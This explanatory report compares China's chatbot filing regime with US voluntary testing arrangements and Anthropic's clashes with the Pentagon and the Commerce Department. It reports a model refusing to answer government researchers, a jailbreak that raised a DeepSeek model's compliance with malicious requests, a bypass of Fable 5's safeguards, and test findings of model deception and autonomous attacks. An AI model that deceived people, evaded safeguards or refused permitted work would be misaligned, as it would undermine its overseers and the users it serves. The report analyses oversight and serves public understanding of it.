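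The low share of Chinese models with approval is weaker evidence for Sheehan's side than it may seem. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models but only about 40 had approval. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so we can't tell how many of the other developers had applied. In May 2024, a Chinese news outlet counted 305 models and found that about 45% had completed the filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

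Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than these quotations suggest. Zhang calls the original requirement a licence and argues that officials later relaxed it. The lawyers she cites may have been describing companies that can use the simpler local registration because they build on a model someone else has filed. This would reconcile most of the evidence, though neither scholar offers this explanation.

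For a company that launches its own public model, the filing works like a licence, whatever Chinese law calls it. The company has to give officials access before launch, and the officials can keep the product off the market without proving that it broke a rule. "Registration" seems a better word for the process when an application is built on a model that has already been filed. Building on a filed model saves small companies much of the cost of a filing, but it makes them depend on a larger company's model.

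The CAC has reasons to make the procedure easier. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024, its head promised to optimise the process and reduce companies' costs.

### What the companies get

The CAC proposed much stricter rules in April 2023 than the government adopted three months later. Zhang compares the two texts in detail.

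| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Rules of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | A wider range of generative AI providers | Only providers of services to the public in China |
| False output | The provider must ensure that content is true and accurate | The provider must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | The provider must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | The provider must suspend or end their service | The provider may warn them or limit some functions |
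| Who issued the text | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other government bodies |

The April draft would have left every company in breach, because no developer could guarantee that a chatbot's answers were always true. The July rules also promise help with training data and computing power.

Some of this help has arrived. By late August 2023, Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations. In 2024, at least 17 city governments promised AI start-ups vouchers towards the cost of computing. Shanghai still runs such a scheme. Its economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), invited companies to apply for three kinds of voucher, for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data.

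The government also invests in AI companies and buys from them. Research that Zhang cites found that government contracts were pivotal for Chinese facial-recognition companies, largely because the contracts gave them access to government data. This is good evidence for one older branch of AI, but a developer of language models may gain less from a police contract, because photographs of faces don't help train a model to write.

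Access to the Chinese market may be worth more than any voucher. China had more than 700 million generative AI users at the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color, and Chinese developers face little competition there from the leading American models. In February 2023, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

Apple's experience shows how much a foreign company will do to offer AI features in China. It launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, in the United States in October 2024, but didn't get Chinese approval for iPhones until July 2026, when six other phone makers were also approved. Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu* reports that Apple replaced Western models with Chinese ones to get approval, and quotes an analyst's estimate that close to 95 million iPhones in China can run the features. Apple completed a separate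 registration for tablets and laptops in November, and the features should reach Chinese users in December, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Apple probably spent some of these two years looking for partners and adapting its software, so the review doesn't account for the whole delay.

Chinese AI companies have also benefited from lenient enforcement. When Zhang wrote in early 2024, the authorities had not yet used the new AI laws to hold any Chinese AI company liable for an infringement. She argues that the government wanted growth because the economy was weak and the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

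But the companies know how quickly this can change. On 2 November 2020, financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans. The next day, Ant Group had to suspend what would have been the largest share offering in history. About a week later, another agency published draft competition rules for online platforms, and regulators in areas from banking to education soon acted too. The crackdown lasted until 2022 and cut the value of China's large technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

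A Chinese developer therefore has a reason to keep officials happy even where the written rules are mild. Regulators can impose severe penalties, and companies can't easily predict what would lead them to do so. This uncertainty may make companies more careful, but it also discourages investment, and companies may focus on whatever they think matters most to officials.

### How much of the bargain is on record

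The softer rules, the vouchers, the app removals and the earlier crackdown are all publicly documented, but the idea that they form a bargain is an inference. No published agreement promises companies support in return for accepting the CAC's review, and Shanghai says its vouchers are meant to spread the use of AI and strengthen the local industry. The leniency might reflect a lack of staff as well as a policy.

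A dispute among officials could also plausibly explain the softer July rules. Three of the bodies that issued them with the CAC, including the science ministry and the main economic planning agency, exist partly to promote industry and technology. Zhang thinks the final text was a compromise in which officials who supported AI development prevailed. If so, the companies may have benefited mainly from that dispute rather than from a bargain. The case for a bargain would be stronger if, for example, a city had refused vouchers to a company for skipping its filing.

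Local governments have their own interest in successful filings. In January, the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated the city's more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). A city that treats filings as an economic achievement has little reason to want strict local reviewers. The central CAC may limit this problem, at least where it does its own testing.

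### What the review protects against

The filing mainly gives the Chinese government control over what chatbots tell the public. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be central to the tests. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the first group of risks in the technical standard includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. The standard also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, and violations of people's privacy and other rights.

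Some of these tests may reduce ordinary harm. A model trained to refuse requests for terrorist propaganda may also refuse some requests for help with an attack. But none of the 31 risks specifically covers a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Under a short passage in the standard, companies should pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but the standard includes no test for them.

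A company could therefore meet every numerical threshold without finding out whether its model is dangerous in these ways. Zhang made much the same criticism of a draft of the standard. She also cited research from 2023 finding that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Chinese developers may have done more testing since then, but the filing standard gives them little reason to.

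In September 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot is open to the public in China. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so it didn't test any filters that DeepSeek adds to its Chinese service. CAISI is also part of the government of the United States, China's main rival. And a model may comply with a malicious request but give useless help. Still, the result suggests that training a model to satisfy the CAC doesn't necessarily make its refusals robust.

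The filing covers a service in China, but many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the service's filters and, with some skill, train it to stop refusing requests.

The filing requirement would also not cover an accident with an unreleased model, like the Hugging Face attack. Zhang warns that the exemptions for internal use and business applications leave a large share of Chinese AI activity almost unregulated.

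### Human-like services and the 2026 campaign

The CAC's concerns extend beyond politics. On 15 July 2026, new rules took effect for human-like AI services, such as chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over a conversation if a user talked about committing suicide. These measures address a real danger to users, but not a catastrophic one as the California law defines it.

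The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents ahead of the rules. Removing a feature is a more substantial response than publishing a policy, but it doesn't show whether the feature was harmful or just too expensive to make compliant. Only one human-like service completed the national filing in September and October.

The CAC also ran an enforcement campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reported in July that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information. By the end of August, only 1,843 services and applications had gone through either national filing or local registration.

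The two figures may count different things, because a "product" could be a small chatbot that a user made on someone else's platform. Some of the 14,000 may also have had a filing and broken another rule. Still, the campaign suggests that officials have to do a lot of policing after launch, even in a country that strictly controls the internet. They can easily recognise an unapproved product because it has no licence, but they still have to look for it.

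### Should other countries require approval?

People who want mandatory checks on frontier models usually propose a system quite different from China's. The government would set a safety standard, an independent body would check each new model against it, and the regulator could block the release of any model that failed. The rule could apply first to the ten or so largest developers, to spare start-ups.

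The best argument for requiring approval before launch is that a delay hurts a developer less when its rivals have to wait too, and a transparency law like SB 53 doesn't make anyone wait. Approval also makes sense where no company could pay for the harm afterwards. And a developer that can't sell its model without good evidence of safety has a strong reason to invest in better tests.

Koonin doubts that a safety test before release would work, because models create too many kinds of risk, customers can use them in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast. He also thinks that requiring approval gives a false impression that a government can stop a capability from spreading. A bank has to accept supervision because it needs a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. He thinks rules that slow only Western developers would give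 up the lead to less accountable countries.

Apple's conduct in China is evidence against part of this argument, because it shows that a government that controls a large market can make a foreign company redesign its product. But Koonin is right that a national licence applies only inside the country. China's approval process kept American models out of Apple's Chinese service but didn't stop people elsewhere from building or using them. A national licence would protect people better against a dangerous product sold in their own country than against a foreign group that used a dangerous model to attack them.

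Koonin would instead require frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He acknowledges that such duties can turn into "compliance theater". He also sees merit in letting supervisors require changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. If they could do this before a launch, and the company had to make the changes before launching, his proposal would come quite close to a licence. The main difference would be that if the supervisors did nothing, the company could launch under his system but not under a licence.

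This difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Waiting protects the public if a model is dangerous, but a slow office can hold up every safe model too. A government could compromise by giving itself a fixed period, say 30 days, to object. Developers would then know the longest delay to expect, but an overworked regulator might run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

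Approval before release also comes too late for risks that arise while a company is building or testing a model. To cover those, a government would have to license large training runs or the use of powerful models inside the company. Officials would then get involved much earlier, which would cause more delays, and they would have to judge a model whose abilities even its developer doesn't yet know.

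China's experience suggests that the number of reviews needn't be the main obstacle. If eight frontier developers each released four major models a year, a regulator would review 32 a year, about as many filings as the CAC completed every two weeks this autumn. But the CAC can decide what counts as an acceptable answer about Chinese politics, and it can check a chatbot's answers by reading them. A regulator can't determine by reading 300 answers whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it would behave differently after testing ended.

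## Why do developers cooperate with the US government when no law requires it?

No US federal law requires AI developers to show a model to the government before releasing it. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for federal review, and by the end of that month six companies had signed safety promises at the White House. Developers may cooperate because they want something the government can give them, or because they fear what it could do to them. Those that value the government's help will probably keep cooperating after an election, but those that are only afraid may stop once the threat fades.

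| Arrangement | What the developer gives | What it gets | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Early access to models, often with weakened safeguards | Expert feedback and a main contact in government | No announced penalty |
| Access for the UK AI Security Institute | Early access to models | Expert feedback | No legal penalty |
| Presidential order of 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Confidentiality, and a say in who else gets the model early | No penalty in the order, but officials have other ways to press a company |
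| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | Public credit, and perhaps a delay in binding rules | No stated consequence |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, which is part of NIST, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the institute and kept the arrangement. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,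 some on models that were still unreleased.

The agreements survived a change of president, so both sides presumably find them useful. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This avoids the flaw in the weekend test described earlier, where the model's refusals hid what it could do. CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in specialists from across government, who may know things about weapons that a company's own staff can't.

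The developer gets this expertise and can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The fixes improved safety, although this account comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could have left the flaws alone, because CAISI can't order a repair or delay a launch.

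CAISI is short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. The government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

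In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that some critics fear the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

A developer might share more with a testing body that never publishes its findings, because the developer can get criticism without public embarrassment. But customers and legislators then can't tell whether the tests led to any changes.

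### What the British institute can offer

The UK AI Security Institute also has no legal power to demand access to a model. The US government can restrict American developers' exports and is a much larger customer, so it has far more power over them than Britain does. Fear therefore explains less of their cooperation with the British institute.

The British institute also publishes unwelcome findings. In early August it warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Altman said the following month that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models became more capable. This suggests that companies see some value in expert testing even when testers may criticise them publicly.

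The British institute is an imperfect comparison, though. The American institute planned from the start to work closely with it in giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback, so a company that shut out the British institute might also annoy the US government. Britain could also pass a law requiring access if companies stopped giving it voluntarily.

### A review that isn't a licence

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a second, more formal review for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for these abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the final decision after consulting other officials.

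The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which receive it early to strengthen their defences. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days. The developer helps choose the partners. The order also calls for protections for confidential information and intellectual property, but leaves the details for later negotiation.

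Section 3(c) of the order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore skip the review and launch its model without violating the order. In China, by contrast, the internet regulator can keep a public chatbot off the market until the regulator is satisfied.

In practice, refusing may be harder. Ropes & Gray warn that companies that stay out could face informal pressure, especially once their competitors take part. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that three weeks after the order, the White House was already urging Meta to submit its models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

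Events that month support her view. An export directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials approved one by one. Neither measure punished a company for leaving the voluntary review, but any developer deciding whether to join would have noticed that the government had other ways to restrict access to models.

### How 90 days became 30

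The White House had planned a longer review. A draft order that Politico published on 22 May gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Trump was due to sign it in late May but postponed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive.

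The signed order gives the government 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft, and adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, so the final text moved nearly four fifths of the way to their position. If the review actually delayed the launch of a model expected to earn $100 million a month, waiting 60 fewer days could be worth about $200 million.

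This is fairly good evidence that the industry influenced the order, although Trump may have needed little persuading. He had favoured deregulation since returning to office, and said he had dropped the first version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. It's also unclear whether adding the Commerce Secretary helps developers. The Commerce Department promotes American business and houses CAISI, but it also issued the export directive against Anthropic.

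The signed order still included a review. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the order an important step and that OpenAI and Google also welcomed it. They may have preferred a short review with confidentiality protections to an unpredictable one, or simply thought it unwise to criticise the president publicly.

### The framework that only participants can read

The agencies completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

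Officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies on 4 August. Shortly before, five Democratic senators had asked the White House how it would evaluate models. They said Americans and leading AI companies needed clear rules instead of changing, temporary instructions.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train for it. But that reason doesn't explain why the public can't know how long a typical review lasts or what officials do when they find a serious problem. Ropes & Gray point out that secrecy also makes things harder for developers, who may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

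At the August meeting, presidential advisers reportedly told the companies that, for now, the review would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on these models, saying that they increase competition and help people defend against cyberattacks. The government can test an open model after its release, but by then the developer can't take back the copies. Leaving these models out therefore seems hard to justify on safety grounds, whatever the benefits for competition.

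The framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman called Astra's review "productive", which could mean that officials found a dangerous flaw and OpenAI fixed it, or only that the meeting went well.

### Four layers on one page

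The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more dangers than the June order, in a single page. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers that each company agreed to:

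- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives the reports

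These promises cover models in training, so they would apply to an accident like the Hugging Face attack without any argument over whether OpenAI had released the model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It also names no enforcer and states no consequences for noncompliance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Trump called it "morally binding". Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023.

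The Accord originally had no deadlines, but officials and the signatories set some on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

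With these dates, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether its controls are good, because "minimum internal standards" could mean whatever the company chooses. The Accord is like a management-based rule without a regulator. It also makes less information public than SB 53, the California law that made OpenAI publish the framework a watchdog later accused it of breaking. Under the Accord, auditors' reports go to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to publish them.

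### Could a broken promise count as deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke its promises under the Accord. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC applied the ban to voluntary commitments in 2011, when it accused Google of breaking privacy promises, including some made under a voluntary scheme for transferring data from Europe.

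The FTC would have a strong case against an AI company that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had. The case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor but installed poor controls, because reasonable people can disagree about what "robust" means. The company could also argue that it made its promises to the president, as a matter of policy, and that no customer relied on them. That argument would be harder if the company had repeated them in its advertising.

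Even if the FTC won, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The normal remedy is an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. Breaking the order can then cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 order. So a first case would do little to punish a company, but the order could turn that company's vague promise into a legal duty. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order, which is a long time in AI.

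An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC has not announced a case over the Accord, and the companies haven't yet reached their first deadline.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump created this group of officials in October to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the country ahead. Ferguson may have to decide whether to take action against companies whose success the group is supposed to promote. He can still enforce the law, but his two roles give developers some reason to expect leniency.

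Sacks argues that securities law and other existing laws would also penalise companies that ignore problems their controls or auditors uncover. That could matter a great deal to Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. An auditor's warning would make it harder for executives to claim they hadn't known about a danger. But a company worried about such evidence might choose a less thorough auditor.

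### What the companies may hope for

Of the benefits developers hope to gain by cooperating, relief from state laws is the best documented. Altman welcomed OpenAI's 2024 testing agreement, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". California's governor was then deciding whether to sign SB 1047, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* points out that the bill, unlike the agreement, carried penalties.

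The signatories don't all want the same reward. OpenAI now wants a federal law that would override state ones (pre-emption). Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has proposed encouraging California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws before Congress adopts the result nationwide. Anthropic opposes overriding the states' AI safety laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. It also supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, 高 reported.

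The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge them, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from early June that would temporarily override some state laws. But the president can't repeal state laws by order, so he can't give developers relief from them on his own.

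No published agreement offers pre-emption in return for submitting a model or signing the Accord. The administration began its campaign against state laws months before either arrangement existed, which suggests that developers didn't have to cooperate to get its support. They may still hope that visible cooperation will help persuade Congress that state laws are unnecessary.

Developers have less reason to hope that cooperating will protect them from antitrust law. Competitors that meet to agree on safety standards can be sued, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The president's signature doesn't make such meetings legal. Ropes & Gray say a 2015 law may protect companies that share certain information about cyber threats, but such sharing is much narrower than an agreement to slow down together. The Accord may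 therefore increase the companies' legal risk.

The evidence that companies cooperate to win government contracts is mostly circumstantial. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* argues that companies need Trump if they want to keep winning large contracts, but it doesn't identify a contract that depended on the Accord. The June order directs a federal agency to help government bodies, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models, so a developer whose model qualifies might gain customers.

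Companies also want the public to trust them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing, three quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote afterwards that the promised audits and reviews should give people more confidence. He may be right, but the Accord can raise public confidence before any audits take place.

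### The argument over self-policing

Trump says that government restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones, and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies are sufficient guardrails. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A better argument is that developers know their models best and can adapt faster than Congress. The Accord also allows for its steps to become law later.

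Critics answer that self-policing leaves the most important decisions to people with a strong financial interest in them. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, likes the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to an independent federal agency. Other safety advocates told Reuters that the laws Sacks relies on can punish a company only after harm occurs. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations described the Accord as an attempt to look responsive without abandoning the administration's view that regulation hinders innovation.

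Samuel Hammond, of the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, was more positive, seeing the Accord as a shift towards acknowledging serious safety concerns that call for closer coordination between companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without the Accord. If Congress wouldn't have passed a safety law, even weak promises could add something to what the states require. The critics would have a much stronger case if politicians used those promises to justify removing the state laws, because mostly unenforceable promises would then replace duties that courts can enforce.

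### A new Congress

The next few months could change what developers get for cooperating. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February, 120 days after 4 October. The Justice Department has also created a task force to coordinate its AI cases and advise on legislation. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force's instructions favour proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

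Congress may want something stricter. In late October it was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that contains many of the Accord's ideas, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which probably makes it harder for Congress to override state laws without replacing them with substantial federal duties. Trump could still veto a bill he considered too strict.

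Democratic committees will also be able to investigate without his approval. Companies that worked closely with him are very likely to be investigated, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. A committee could subpoena the auditors' reports that the Accord keeps inside the companies, or question CAISI staff under oath about what they found and whether anyone told them to keep quiet. Developers that joined these arrangements partly for confidentiality might then share less, unless they valued the testing itself.

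## What happens when a government cuts off a developer's customers?

In 2026, the US government twice cut Anthropic off from customers. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models over a reported weakness in their safeguards. In February the government wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on what people could do with its models, but the June order pushed the company to tighten them.

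### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see how the military used the model. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while the terms were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

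That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected the military to call it in real time to ask for exceptions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*,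 argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool.

If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide than about surveillance and weapons. A ban on mass surveillance matters most where the law allows surveillance that Anthropic considers unacceptable. In those cases, the Pentagon wanted to follow the law and its own judgement.

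On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company.

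The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael's memo setting out the risk dated 2 March and Hegseth's formal determination dated 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter about the determination, yet on the same day Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

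### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

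| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a prior hearing | Unconstitutional | Excusable, given the urgency |
| Present effect | A permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

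The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the military installed it. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The court also accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, soldiers could die. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

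Lin read some of this evidence differently. The refusals came from Anthropic's commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using instead of the government version, and the company had worked with the agency to fix them. An executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

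For now, contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California injunction protects the company's business with other agencies. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would take the case.

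### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported for Anadolu Agency that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

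The Commerce Department used its export powers, which normally let it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access to such technology inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

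The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic answered that the problem was minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any bypass. It also said that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company later tested several older and weaker models, which could also reproduce the report's results.

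Even if those tests are right, the government had reason to worry about more than the report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public, and somebody had got past some of them within three days, so officials couldn't know how far the next person would get. However, according to Anthropic, the government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, so it already had staff who could have assessed the report before the shutdown.

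### What Anthropic gave to get the order lifted

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had changed a safeguard by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

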